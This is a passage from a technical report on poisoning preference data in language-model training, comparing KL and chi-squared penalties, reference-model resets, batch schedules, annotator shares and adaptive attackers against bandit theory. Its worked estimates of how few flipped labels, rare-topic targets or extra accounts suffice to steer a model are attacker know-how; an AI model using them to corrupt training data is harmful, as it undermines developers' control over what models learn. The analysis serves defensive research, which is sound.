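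They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling overrated. If 1% of responses used the best one, the average reward would rise by only about 0.02, and the KL divergence would be about 13. At β = 0.1 the penalty would be 1.3, far more than the gain in reward, so training would not favor that sequence.

This is reassuring about ordinary training errors, but the reward models were not poisoned. The theorem that guarantees good outcomes with light tails also assumes that errors are independent of usefulness, whereas an attacker places errors deliberately. Developers can rule out the extreme case by capping the rewards, a remedy Kwa and colleagues mention. A cap also restores the drift bound, with R equal to the width of the permitted range.

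### A penalty that grows faster

Even with bounded rewards, a factor of exp(R/β) can let the model move far from the reference. Huang and colleagues argue that KL is too weak to stop a model from overfitting to errors in its preference data. They add a chi-squared penalty, which penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log z in the loss with z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It also clips the difference in this term between the two responses, so unanimous labels no longer push that difference towards infinity.

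The optimal policy can now raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, instead of exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 11 instead of 22,000. In the earlier example, with a reference probability of 0.01% and a forged margin of 1, the target's probability under the new condition is 0.09%, compared with 69% under KL alone.

χPO also keeps the KL term, so the lower limit on a response's probability relative to the reference model is still of the order of exp(−R/β). No response's probability falls to zero, so honest comparisons continue to arrive and a long attack still requires many poisoned labels.

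A strong penalty also holds back good responses that the reference model rarely produces, and so does raising β in DPO. Huang and colleagues construct an example in which DPO either overfits or is far too cautious at every value of β, while χPO does well with a suitable setting. They considered honest but limited data and did not test χPO against an attacker.

### Resetting the reference model

All these limits are measured from the reference model. If developers replace it with the latest model after every round, each round starts from the place where the last one ended. After n rounds with rewards r₁ to rₙ,

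πₙ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp((r₁ + … + rₙ)/β).

The bound becomes exp(±nR/β), as if β had shrunk to β/n. Xiong and colleagues' warning that the rewards eventually dominate follows directly. The table gives the target's probability when it starts at 0.01%, β is 1 and the forged margin is 1 in every round:

| Rounds | Fixed reference | Reference reset every round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.5% |
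| 10 | 0.03% | 69% |
| 15 | 0.03% | 99.7% |

The attack fails against a fixed reference however long it lasts, but the same false margin takes over the model when the reference is reset each round. The number of labels the attacker has to flip also stops growing, according to a calculation made for this comparison. The calculation assumes 10,000 comparisons between random responses in each round, with the same true and forged rewards as before. The target is compared with a rival about 20,000 times over the whole run, however many rounds there are, because the odds of the model producing a rival shrink by a factor of e each round. The attacker flips 46% of these labels, or about 9,200, which is 4.6% of all labels after 20 rounds and 0.09% after 1,000.

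The figures assume that the reward model outputs the full margin in every round. The attack would actually start more slowly, since only about two comparisons in the first round would include the target. But the pattern is the same as in the bandit case, because the formula for πₙ is the exponential-weights rule behind EXP3, with the sum of past rewards in the exponent.

Resetting the reference model also helps honest labels move the model back, but only while the model still produces responses that compete with the attacker's target. If the attack continues until the model has almost stopped producing them, hardly any honest comparisons will remain to reverse its effect.

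A moving average, like the one Asghari and colleagues use, should only delay the process, because the policy can always move a certain distance from the average, and the average then follows. Of the setups discussed so far, only a permanently fixed reference, as in Dong and colleagues' recipe, sets a limit that doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

### How β enters the attacker's sample count

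*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* gives the only explicit attack bounds that include β and the reference model. The attacker adds pairs to a fixed dataset, and can write responses with whatever feature differences the attack requires. The paper first shows which forged reward produces a chosen target policy π† exactly:

r(x, y) = β·[log π†(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

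The attacker has to forge a larger reward when the model is tied more strongly to the reference model or when the target is rarer. The required reward is the margin in the first table, stated for a whole policy.

For RLHF with a KL penalty, the upper bound on the number of added pairs has two terms. The first is proportional to

β²·(KL(π†‖π_ref) − ε)²,

where ε is the divergence that the attacker will tolerate between the target policy and the trained one. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 multiplies this term by 100, all else being equal. The distance to the target matters as well. A policy that gives 90% to a class of responses has a KL divergence of 3.8 from a reference model that gives the class 1%, and 8.0 from one that gives it 0.01%. For a small ε, the first term is about four times as high in the second case.

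The second term is proportional to the size of the existing dataset and doesn't contain β, so with enough existing data the anchor hardly affects the bound. Both terms also depend on how varied the existing data are.

The DPO results look different. With existing data, the upper bound contains the factor n·β + λ, where n is the number of existing pairs and λ is the weight of a separate penalty on changes to the model's parameters. If there are no existing data, the paper proves a tighter count of about

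3.6·λ·(distance between the target's and the reference model's parameters)²,

ignoring the attacker's tolerance. There is no β in this formula, because the attacker can compensate for a smaller β by writing pairs whose features differ more. An annotator who can only flip labels on the developer's pairs doesn't have that freedom. So the anchor's strength may matter more against label flips than against an attacker who supplies the text.

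### The one experiment that varies β

Pathmanathan and colleagues appear to have published the only experiment that compares different values of β on poisoned preference data. They trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on data containing a backdoor, at poisoning rates of 4% and 5%, and found that the poison was more effective at lower β. They attribute this to a lower β letting the model move further from its starting point, as the drift bound also implies.

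The direction of the effect agrees with the theory, but the experiment can't confirm its size. It covers one model and one kind of attack, with a fixed dataset and a single reference model. It also uses DPO, where the bound doesn't strictly hold and the length of training matters too. Pathmanathan and colleagues' other results all use β = 0.1, as does Dong and colleagues' recipe.

No published experiment appears to compare a fixed reference model with one that resets while an attacker poisons successive rounds. The calculations above predict a large difference. At a high β, a fixed reference should keep the target near its starting probability, while resets should let the effect of the same false labels accumulate until the model follows the target.

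## What does the attacker lose when the model is updated in batches?

In the dueling-bandit example, the learner updates after every comparison and drops the rival after 153 comparisons. A language model trained in rounds keeps producing the rival response until the round ends, so annotators keep adding honest results that the attacker has to outweigh.

### A first round of 100 or 250,000 comparisons

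A simple example, made for this reference, shows what the attacker loses from the delay. The learner compares the target response with one other response, and the target's true win rate is 40%. After each round, the learner adopts whichever response has won more often and drops the other.

If the first round has 250,000 comparisons between the target and its rival, the target wins about 100,000 of them without tampering, and the attacker needs 25,001 flips to give it a majority. If the rounds instead start at 100 comparisons and double each time, the target wins about 40 of the first 100 without tampering, and 11 flips give it a majority. Under either schedule, the learner then drops the rival and the attacker stops flipping comparisons.

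Winning 51 comparisons out of 100 is weak evidence for a learner to act on. RUCB would drop the rival only if the rival's win rate plus its optimism bonus fell below one half. With α = 1 and a run of a million comparisons, that bonus is 0.372 after 100 comparisons and 0.0074 after 250,000. The attacker would then need 48 flips in the small round and about 26,900 in the large one. The early attack therefore takes more than four times as many flips as it does against the less cautious learner, but the large round still takes 560 times as many as the small one.

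Whether the number of flipped labels grows more slowly than the total number of labels depends on how the developer adds data. If the rounds are equal in size, the attacker in the example has to flip just over 10% of the labels in the first round. If the developer keeps adding rounds of 250,000 labels, the number of flips stays at 25,001 and their share of all labels falls towards zero. If the developer instead keeps to three rounds and makes each one larger, the share stays at 3.3%.

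These figures count only the comparisons that bear on the target, so large rounds protect better against broad attacks than against narrow ones. A round of 250,000 labels across all subjects might include only 100 on the attacker's target subject, and 11 flipped labels could again be enough unless the reward model generalizes from honest labels on other subjects.

### Keeping or discarding old labels

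Now suppose the learner never drops the loser completely. In each round after the first, 5% of the 250,000 comparisons still put the target against the rival. That makes 12,500 comparisons per round, of which the rival would win 7,500 without poisoning. The learner can choose the leader using all the labels so far or only those from the latest round.

For an attacker who is present from the start and flips only as much as necessary, the choice hardly matters. Either way, the attack takes just over 25,000 flips in the first round and about 1,250 in each later one. It matters a great deal if the attacker leaves early or arrives late:

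| Situation | Learner keeps all labels | Learner uses only the latest round |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker flips 50,000 labels in the first round, then stops | Target stays ahead for about 20 more rounds | Target loses its lead after the next round |
| Attacker arrives after three honest rounds | 33,751 flips over five rounds | 1,251 flips in one round |

An attacker who starts late struggles when labels are pooled, because the rival already leads by 55,000 wins and each round offers only 12,500 chances to reduce that lead. Pooling therefore protects a model with a long history of honest labels, but it also retains labels that were poisoned early.

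Published versions of iterative DPO differ in whether they keep preference pairs from earlier rounds. Dong and colleagues add each round's pairs to the earlier ones. Lan and colleagues describe a loop that divides the prompts into equal subsets, freezes the policy while it responds to one subset, and trains only on the resulting pairs. Discarded labels can still affect later rounds of this loop, because each round starts from the weights that the last one produced.

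Bandit algorithms that discard old data also differ in how long a false result lasts. The learner in *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) fits a reward model at the start of each epoch (the paper's term for a round) using only data from the previous epoch. It balances reward against coverage, so it keeps trying options that look poor, and an attacker would have to poison the evidence on them again in every epoch. One of the algorithms in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) also makes fresh estimates each epoch, but it never readmits an arm that it has dropped for a given context, so a successful attack in a single epoch can be enough.

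### How few updates a learner needs

The oracle argument for ordinary bandits bounds the total corruption the attacker needs by a multiple of the learner's regret. The argument also covers learners that update in batches, because it doesn't require an update after every pull. If batching adds little to the learner's regret, the bound rises only slightly.

A bandit learner can keep regret low with very few batches. In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) analyse a learner that pulls all the remaining arms equally often during each batch, then drops those that look clearly worse. In the last batch, it pulls only the leader. If the best arm leads by a fixed gap, about log T batches over T rounds give the best possible regret, up to logarithmic factors. If the arms may be arbitrarily close, about log log T batches achieve the best worst-case rate, √T. For a million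 rounds, that is roughly 20 and 4 batches, using base-2 logarithms.

The batches have to start small. With T rounds, M batches and a fixed gap, the first batch in Gao and colleagues' schedule has T^(1/M) pulls, and the running total grows by that factor with each later batch. Three batches in a million rounds end after 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 pulls. Regret also grows as T^(1/M), which for a million rounds is 100 with three batches and 10 with six, before constants and logarithms. No schedule can do much better, even if the learner sets the batch sizes as it goes.

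Results for learning from comparisons are similar. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) proves upper and lower regret bounds that both contain the factor T^(1/B) for B rounds of comparisons. According to *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022), log T rounds are enough for asymptotically optimal regret when one arm beats all the others. For linear rewards with contexts drawn independently from one distribution, *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (2026) cites algorithms that need only about log log T updates. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) concludes that batching constrains a learner only when there are far fewer than log T batches, as often happens in clinical trials.

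Preference training often uses only a few batches of equal size, which is a poor schedule under this theory. The learner has no evidence to act on during the first batch, and Gao and colleagues' lower bound implies a worst-case regret of at least Δ·t₁/4, where Δ is the smallest gap and t₁ is the length of the first batch. With three equal batches, t₁ is T/3, so the bound is ΔT/12, which grows linearly with T. Such a learner isn't no-regret, so the theorems that guarantee a sublinear attack cost don't apply to it.

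### Longer batches can also help the attacker

Once the attacker has misled the learner, the learner acts on the false conclusion until the next update. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, prove that with M batches of preset length and total corruption C, worst-case regret is at least of the order

T^(1/M)·(K + C^(1 − 1/M)).

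For a million rounds and C = 1,000, the part of this bound that contains C is about 10,000 with three batches and 1,400 with twenty, ignoring constants. The same corruption can therefore do about seven times as much damage with three batches, even though Hu and Chen's attacker has to alter the rewards before seeing which arm the learner pulls. Their batched algorithm, which they believe is the first robust one for this problem, nearly matches the bound when there are at least log T batches, but a gap remains when there are fewer.

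An attacker can target the epoch lengths themselves. BARBAR, an earlier robust algorithm, makes its next epoch longer when arms appear to have similar rewards, because similar arms take more pulls to tell apart. An attacker can use the whole budget in one epoch to lengthen the next, so that the learner pulls bad arms more often. Hu and Chen fix the lengths in advance, with each epoch 4 to 4.7 times as long as the one before, which reduces the damage from the order of K·C to the order of C. A developer who orders extra labels whenever two responses look close in quality may be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

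Zhang and Wang use longer epochs as a defence. They study platforms that may favour one seller or creator over another only if the first truly earns a higher reward. Their attacker sees the context and the chosen arm before altering the reward. Corruption that grows only as a power of log T can cause their undefended algorithm for linear rewards to have regret that grows linearly in T.

The robust algorithm for smooth, nonlinear rewards lengthens its epochs to dilute a fixed corruption budget C. Its formula for epoch length gives every epoch, except possibly the last, at least a constant times C rounds, with extra logarithmic factors, so the attacker can alter only a limited share of each such epoch. The robust algorithm for linear rewards extends its initial random exploration in proportion to C. It also widens the margin required to prefer one arm by an amount proportional to C/t. Its regret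 is on the order of log²T + C, compared with log²T without an attack.

In the two-response example, dilution means making the first round at least ten times as long as the attacker's budget, C. A budget of 1,000 flips can't give the target a majority in a round of at least 10,000 comparisons, barring chance variation in the honest labels. But Zhang and Wang assume that the learner knows C in advance. Dilution also fails if the attacker controls a fixed share of the labels, because a longer round then contains proportionally more false labels.

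Protecting only the first epoch isn't enough, because an attacker can save the budget for later epochs. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) considers this case and accounts for the extra regret when the learner then eliminates the best arm.

### How often real systems update

Developers have a good deal of freedom over how often to update. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and varied how often the model that generates responses received the latest weights. For instruction following, they trained for 1,500 steps and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

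| Steps between updates of the generating model | Updates in 1,500 steps, about | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 83.1% |
| 5 | 300 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 150 | 81.6% |
| Never | 0 | 53.2% |

On the mathematics benchmark Math500, updating the model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step (58.9% and 58.7%). A developer could therefore use much longer rounds, perhaps to dilute an attack, without an obvious loss of quality. But the experiments had no attacker, and all the feedback came from a fixed reward model or an answer checker, so an attacker would have had to corrupt the reward model beforehand.

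Few companies disclose how often they retrain on live user feedback, but Cursor, which makes a code editor, does. Its Tab model suggests the user's next edit and learns from which suggestions users accept. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step. They add that most other providers train on static datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model only every few months.

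Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learns in a similar way. Cursor produces a new version as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from user interactions, and Cursor tests the new version for regressions before releasing it. Both Cursor systems train on data from the current model or one very close to it, so they resemble the learner that uses only the latest round.

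| System | Time or data between updates | Source of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Online RLHF (Asghari and colleagues) | 64 comparisons | Simulated rater |
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | Users |
| Cursor Composer | Five hours or more | Users |
| RLHF at Anthropic and Meta, as Xiong and colleagues described it in 2023 | Typically a week | Human annotators |
| Iterative DPO (Dong and colleagues) | 20,000 prompts, for three rounds | Reward model |

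Of the systems that learn from new comparisons, Asghari and colleagues' system is closest to a bandit that updates after every pull, with about 310 updates in its first 20,000 comparisons. Dong and colleagues' recipe makes three updates in total, so an adaptive attacker has only two chances to respond to an updated model before the last round.

Cursor's systems update often, but each update uses a large amount of feedback. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which is roughly 25 to 33 million per update cycle, although not every request leads to a suggestion. An attacker who wanted to change Tab's suggestions in general would face enormous batches. But if the attacker targeted something that comes up in one request in a million, such as a rarely used software library, each cycle would include only about 30 relevant requests.

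## What changes when the attacker is one annotator among many?

An annotator can falsify only their own labels, whereas a bandit attacker can overwrite the result of any round. Other annotators keep giving honest labels on similar pairs. Kusaka and colleagues assume that external annotators label every pair, but their attacker still picks the most efficient flips from the whole dataset. A single annotator can choose only from the small part they label, unless they control several accounts. Wu and colleagues, who studied how to promote a single response, mention fake and compromised accounts as ways to supply many false labels.

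### How large a share turns the majority

Suppose honest annotators prefer the target to its rival with probability p. The attacker supplies a share ε of the comparisons between the two and always votes for the target. The target's overall win rate is then ε + (1 − ε)p, which exceeds one half when

ε > (½ − p)/(1 − p).

| Target's honest win rate | Reward gap under Bradley-Terry | Share the attacker needs |
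|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.04 | 2% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 17% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 44% |

A small minority can therefore decide a close contest, but overturning a clear preference takes almost half of the labels.

The threshold matters more than the number of rounds. Applying Lyu and colleagues' formula for RUCB to an annotator with a fixed share of the comparisons gives the following figures, for an honest win rate of 40% and the same settings as before (a million rounds, α = 1 and a 5% chance of failure):

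| Attacker's share | Target's win rate | Comparisons until the rival drops out | Attacker's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 49% | Rival stays | No number is enough |
| 20% | 52% | About 61,000 | About 12,200 |
| 25% | 55% | About 9,800 | About 2,400 |
| 50% | 70% | About 610 | About 305 |

When the attacker's share is above the threshold, the number of votes the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as in the bandit theorems. Below the threshold, the attacker can't win in the long run but can still slow the learner down. If the attacker's share is 15%, the learner needs about 244,000 comparisons to discard the target, instead of 2,400 without an attacker.

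An attacker below the threshold may also succeed by chance if the learner acts on little evidence. In a first round of 100 comparisons, the target has about a 2% chance of winning a majority if all the votes are honest, and about a 17% chance if the attacker casts ten of them.

Under a KL penalty, a bare majority may not be enough. In the earlier example with β = 0.1 and a fixed reference model, the target needed a win rate of 76% to go from 0.01% to 90% of responses. If the target wins 40% of honest comparisons, the attacker needs to supply 60% of the labels to reach a 76% win rate. If developers reset the reference model every round, a win rate of 51% would bring the same target to 50% of responses in about 23 rounds.

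### A small overall share can be a local majority

An attacker's influence depends on their share of the comparisons that bear on the target. If a dataset of 100,000 comparisons includes only 30 on some rare topic, and the target wins 12 of those (40%), seven added votes, or 0.007% of the dataset, give it a majority of 19 out of 37. Honest labels on other topics may not help much, since ordinary feedback did little to dilute the poison in *LLM Hypnosis*.

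Random assignment makes such a local majority unlikely. An annotator who labels 1% of all pairs would receive, on average, fewer than one of the 30 pairs on the chosen topic. An attacker who would accept any topic has better odds. If there are 1,000 topics with ten pairs each, an annotator who labels 5% of all pairs would receive at least two of the ten on about 86 topics, enough to pass the 17% threshold on those topics.

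Chatbot users choose their own prompts, so random assignment doesn't limit them. Specialist annotators may also label much of the data in a narrow field if developers send them the pairs that match their expertise.

*Hail to the Thief* (2025) compares local and overall control in online reinforcement learning with several participants. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In one setup, malicious participants contribute some of the responses in a group. The attack failed when their share was very low. The analysis suggests that contributing half of the responses is ideal for the attacker and that contributing a fifth should still work.

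In the other arrangement, a malicious participant supplies every response in the group for some prompts. This attack succeeded almost as often when fewer participants were malicious. The two tests used different attacks, so their success rates aren't directly comparable, and the attackers supplied responses rather than preference labels. Still, controlling every response to a few prompts worked at rates of malicious participation where controlling a few responses per group did not.

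### Attackers who cannot choose their rounds

*Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack* (Guan, Ji and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who acts in each round with a fixed probability ρ, whichever arm the learner pulls, and can then change the reward by any amount. The number of attacks therefore grows linearly with T, which is far more than the attacker in the earlier bandit theorems would need.

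Their learners judge each arm by its median reward instead of its average, so a few extreme values have little effect. The median alone doesn't protect UCB, because a single false reward on the first pull of the best arm can stop the learner from ever returning to it. Guan and colleagues therefore add regular exploration, which becomes rarer over time. They prove that regret still grows only as log T if ρ stays below a threshold. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ and a gap Δ between the two best arms, the condition is

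ρ < Φ(Δ/(4σ)) − ½,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The limit is about 1% when Δ is a tenth of σ, 19% when it is 2σ, and 48% when it is 8σ. As with votes, close contests are easy to corrupt and the limit approaches one half for clear ones.

In simulations with ten arms, a gap of 2σ and 100,000 rounds, both median-based learners kept regret logarithmic at ρ = 12.5% and ρ = 30%, while ordinary UCB and ε-greedy had linear regret. The guarantee seems conservative, because 30% is above the proven limit and the simulations used much less exploration than the theorem requires.

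The method offers less protection for preference labels. The median of a set of yes-or-no labels is the majority vote, so the threshold is again (½ − p)/(1 − p).

Other theorems let the learner keep track of who supplied which feedback. Mitra, Adibi and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents*, consider M bandit learners that share what they find, a fraction α of which are adversarial. The regret of each honest learner grows as

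(α + 1/√M)·√(dT),

where d is the number of features, and no algorithm can do much better. If 10% of the learners are adversarial, the first factor is 0.2 with 100 learners and 0.11 with 10,000. Recruiting more honest learners reduces the noise, but the adversaries' contribution stays the same unless their share falls. Regret per round nevertheless goes to zero, so a fixed adversarial share doesn't give the attacker permanent control.

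*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies the setting closest to online RLHF. In every episode, M sources each compare the learner's latest trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. A source may be systematically wrong, but the total error in its preference probabilities over all T episodes is at most ω. When the effects of actions on the environment are already known, as they are for a language model, regret grows roughly as √(T/M) + ω, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the lower bound has the same form.

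With 10,000 episodes and ω = 100, increasing the number of sources from one to 100 cuts the first term from 100 to 10 but leaves the second at 100. A learner that pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased can do much worse, with regret on the order of ω√T. Here that is 10,000, so the learner could lose a constant amount in every episode.

These results are better suited to a pool of annotators who share a bias than to a pool with one liar. The limit ω applies to each source separately, so if one annotator out of 100 lies throughout, that person's total error and the upper bound on regret both grow linearly with T. But a single liar changes the average label by at most one percentage point, which would matter only when annotators are almost evenly split between two responses.

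*Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models a recommender system in which corrupted users behave normally most of the time. Users arrive at random, and the system groups those with similar tastes. The regret from false feedback grows in proportion to the total amount of that feedback, C, apart from logarithmic factors. If C grows sublinearly over time, this regret therefore does too, provided that the system knows a bound on C.

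Their tests ran for a million rounds, with corrupted users reversing their feedback only in the first 20,000. The system flagged users whose apparent tastes differed from those of their group. The table gives the AUC, the chance that it rates a random corrupted user as more suspicious than a random honest one (50% would be guessing):

| Data | Corrupted users | AUC after 200,000 rounds | AUC after a million |
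|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 10% | 60% | 86% |
| Movielens | 10% | 65% | 85% |
| Amazon | 3.5% | 64% | 84% |
| Yelp | 30.9% | 45% | 63% |

In the synthetic test, each of the 1,000 users had given about 200 pieces of feedback by the first measurement, yet detection was only slightly better than chance.

### Does labelling each pair several times help?

When a pair has only one label, an attacker who provides it decides the result. When three annotators label the pair and the majority decides, the attacker needs at least one of the other two to agree. That happens for 19% of pairs if honest annotators prefer the attacker's target 10% of the time, and for 64% if they prefer it 40% of the time.

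Majority voting does not change the threshold, however. It makes the leading side's win rate larger, even if that side leads only because of false votes. These are the target's win rates when the honest rate is 40% and the developer draws annotators at random from a pool:

| Attacker's share of the pool | One label | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 35% | 32% |
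| 10% | 46% | 44% | 43% |
| 25% | 55% | 57% | 59% |

Collecting several labels per pair therefore helps against a small group of attackers but hurts slightly against a large one. It helps most if the developer also prevents one person from labelling the same pair through several accounts. The defence R-P2R depends on a similar limit for each trajectory.

Preference datasets differ in how many labels each pair has. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs with four labels each, two from experts and two from crowdworkers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses both, along with a dataset in which most comparisons have a single labeller. It had to discard the single-label comparisons to measure disagreement. *ResponseRank* trains on one random label per MultiPref pair to "simulate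 typical RLHF data collection".

MultiPref's 227 annotators supplied an average of 184 labels each, or 0.44% of the total. If assignments were random, an attacker would need to control about 38 accounts with average label counts to turn a 40% win rate into a majority, but only five to do the same with a 49% win rate.

Extra labels also help only if they affect training. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that DPO typically treats a pair on which annotators disagree the same as a unanimous one. A narrow majority that includes false votes then counts as much as a consensus.

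### Honest disagreement hides false labels

Annotators disagree often enough that one more dissenting label attracts little attention. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds diverging preferences in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs. It reports agreement of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a project in which labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, even after being screened for agreement with the researchers' labels.

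Ordinary disagreement between annotators can hide a small attack. If an annotator flips 5% of their labels at random, their agreement with an honest colleague falls from 72.6% to 70.3%. Over 184 labels, that drop is too small to distinguish from chance, because an honest annotator's agreement rate has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points. Detecting it at two standard errors would take roughly 1,600 labels from that person. An annotator who flipped every label would agree only 27% of the time and would be easy to spot.

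Having several people label each item exposes careless workers. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinions on Reddit, had eight people label each post and removed anyone who matched the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time. After the study replaced the removed workers' labels, agreement rose from 0.75 to 0.87 in one affected batch and from 0.71 to 0.91 in the other. An attacker who lied about one topic and answered everything else honestly would easily pass this test.

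Letting annotators mark ties might make lies easier to spot. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained experts with outside annotators on 209 pairs of responses, and both groups could mark a tie. The two groups gave the same answer for 70% of pairs and opposite answers for 4.5%. Most of the disagreement involved a tie, so an annotator who repeatedly gave the opposite answer would be unusual.

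Removing suspicious annotators can change the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, and the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency was biased in particular directions, so collecting more labels from the same kind of people would not average it out.

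### When one annotator counts for more than one vote

The calculations so far give every label equal weight. Some methods for handling diverse preferences instead fit a separate reward function to each person's labels and then combine them, which lets a person exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labellers, each of whom values one feature. Response a has half a unit of each feature, and response b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second.

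With honest labels, a has the higher total reward, 1 to b's ¾. The first labeller prefers b, and can get it by answering as if they disliked the second feature as much as they like the first. The combined weight on the second feature is then zero, so b scores higher, ¾ to a's ½.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic labeller out of k can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a feature that nobody cares about. Taking the median of each weight across labellers greatly reduces the incentive to lie if everyone labels enough varied pairs. Any method that removes the incentive completely can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable total reward.

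An annotator's influence also grows when developers use human labels to train a model that then labels the rest of the data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) tests this with a small labelling model and a larger model trained on its labels. The researchers poisoned 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the human data by flipping labels on pairs of responses that differed greatly in harmfulness. The larger model became steadily more harmful as the share of flipped labels rose, although weighting each label by the small model's confidence reduced the damage. The larger model was not trained on the flipped labels directly, but they biased the labels that the small model gave to new pairs.

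## Do adaptive attackers keep their cost advantage?

The attackers in the bandit theorems watch the learner and respond, but an attacker on a language model may have to choose the false labels in advance. The adaptive advantage is the minimum cost of an attack fixed in advance divided by the minimum cost of one that reacts, for the same learner and goal. If a fixed attack takes at least 1,000 label flips and a reactive one takes at least 100, the advantage is 10.

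An attack can be fixed in advance as a list or as a rule. A list gives the alterations round by round, such as "in round 7, record the target as the winner". A rule gives the conditions for an alteration, such as "whenever the target loses, flip the label". An attacker following a rule has to see each pair but doesn't need to know how the learner is doing. Much of the advantage that adaptive attackers have in bandit theory is over attackers who use lists.

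### Seeing the learner's choice first

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) introduced a model in which the learner sets a probability for each arm, the attacker alters the arms' rewards, and the learner then draws an arm. Theorists often call this attacker a weak adversary, although it knows everything that happened in earlier rounds. A strong adversary also sees the current draw before altering the rewards.

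*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) proves that with K arms, a strong adversary can cause K times as much regret as a weak one with the same budget. The gap in the budget needed to control a learner can be far larger. A strong adversary may need only O(log T), while a weak one has to lower the best arm's reward in all T rounds in case the learner pulls it.

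In the earlier two-armed example, the strong adversary changes rewards by a total of 120 units over a million rounds. A weak adversary who subtracts 0.4 from arm A's reward in every round changes them by 400,000 units, about 3,300 times as much. But 399,880 of those units are subtracted from rewards the learner never sees.

*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difference between strong and weak adversaries can be treated as a difference in how corruption is counted. A strong adversary could choose an alteration for every arm before the learner draws one, and only the alteration to the pulled arm would count toward its corruption budget. For a weak adversary, the largest alteration counts, whichever arm the learner pulls. Annotators are in the strong adversary's position, because a policy of always preferring the target uses none of the budget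 on pairs they never receive.

For linear bandits with d features, Liu and colleagues find that a corruption budget of C adds regret on the order of √d·C under a weak adversary, which acts before seeing the learner's choice, and d·C under a strong one, which acts after seeing it. With 100 features, the multipliers on C are 10 and 100. The gap exists only if the learner chooses at random, because an attacker who knows a deterministic learner's history can work out its next choice without seeing it.

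Di and Gu (2026) explain in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* how randomness creates the gap. Many algorithms divide each observed reward by the probability of the action that produced it. If an action has a 1% probability, changing its reward by 0.1 shifts the estimate by 10. A strong adversary can wait for such an action and alter nothing else. A weak adversary has to use some of its budget in every round and gets the large shift in only 1% of them. Di and Gu's algorithm avoids dividing by these probabilities, though a strong adversary's budget still adds regret on the order of d·C.

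### Comparisons that never take place

Lyu and colleagues similarly argue that in dueling bandits, an attacker who alters results before the learner picks a pair wastes effort on pairs the learner never compares. They don't calculate how much effort is wasted, but a simple case worked out for this report gives a rough idea.

Suppose RUCB runs on two arms with α = 1. The target arm would win 40% of comparisons without an attack, and the attacker makes it win all of them. After n comparisons, RUCB compares the arms again in round t only if n ≤ 4·ln t. It therefore compares them 56 times in a million rounds, and the attacker has to flip about 34 of the results.

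| Attacker | Results altered, about |
|---|---|
| Reacts to each pair | 34 |
| Fixed list, knows how RUCB works | 34 |
| Fixed list, can't tell when the arms will meet | 600,000 |

The advantage is about 18,000 over the uninformed list and 1 over the informed one. Because the target wins every comparison, the learner's path is deterministic. The attacker can calculate beforehand that the learner will compare the arms in the first ten rounds, then in rounds 13, 16 and 21, and so on at growing intervals.

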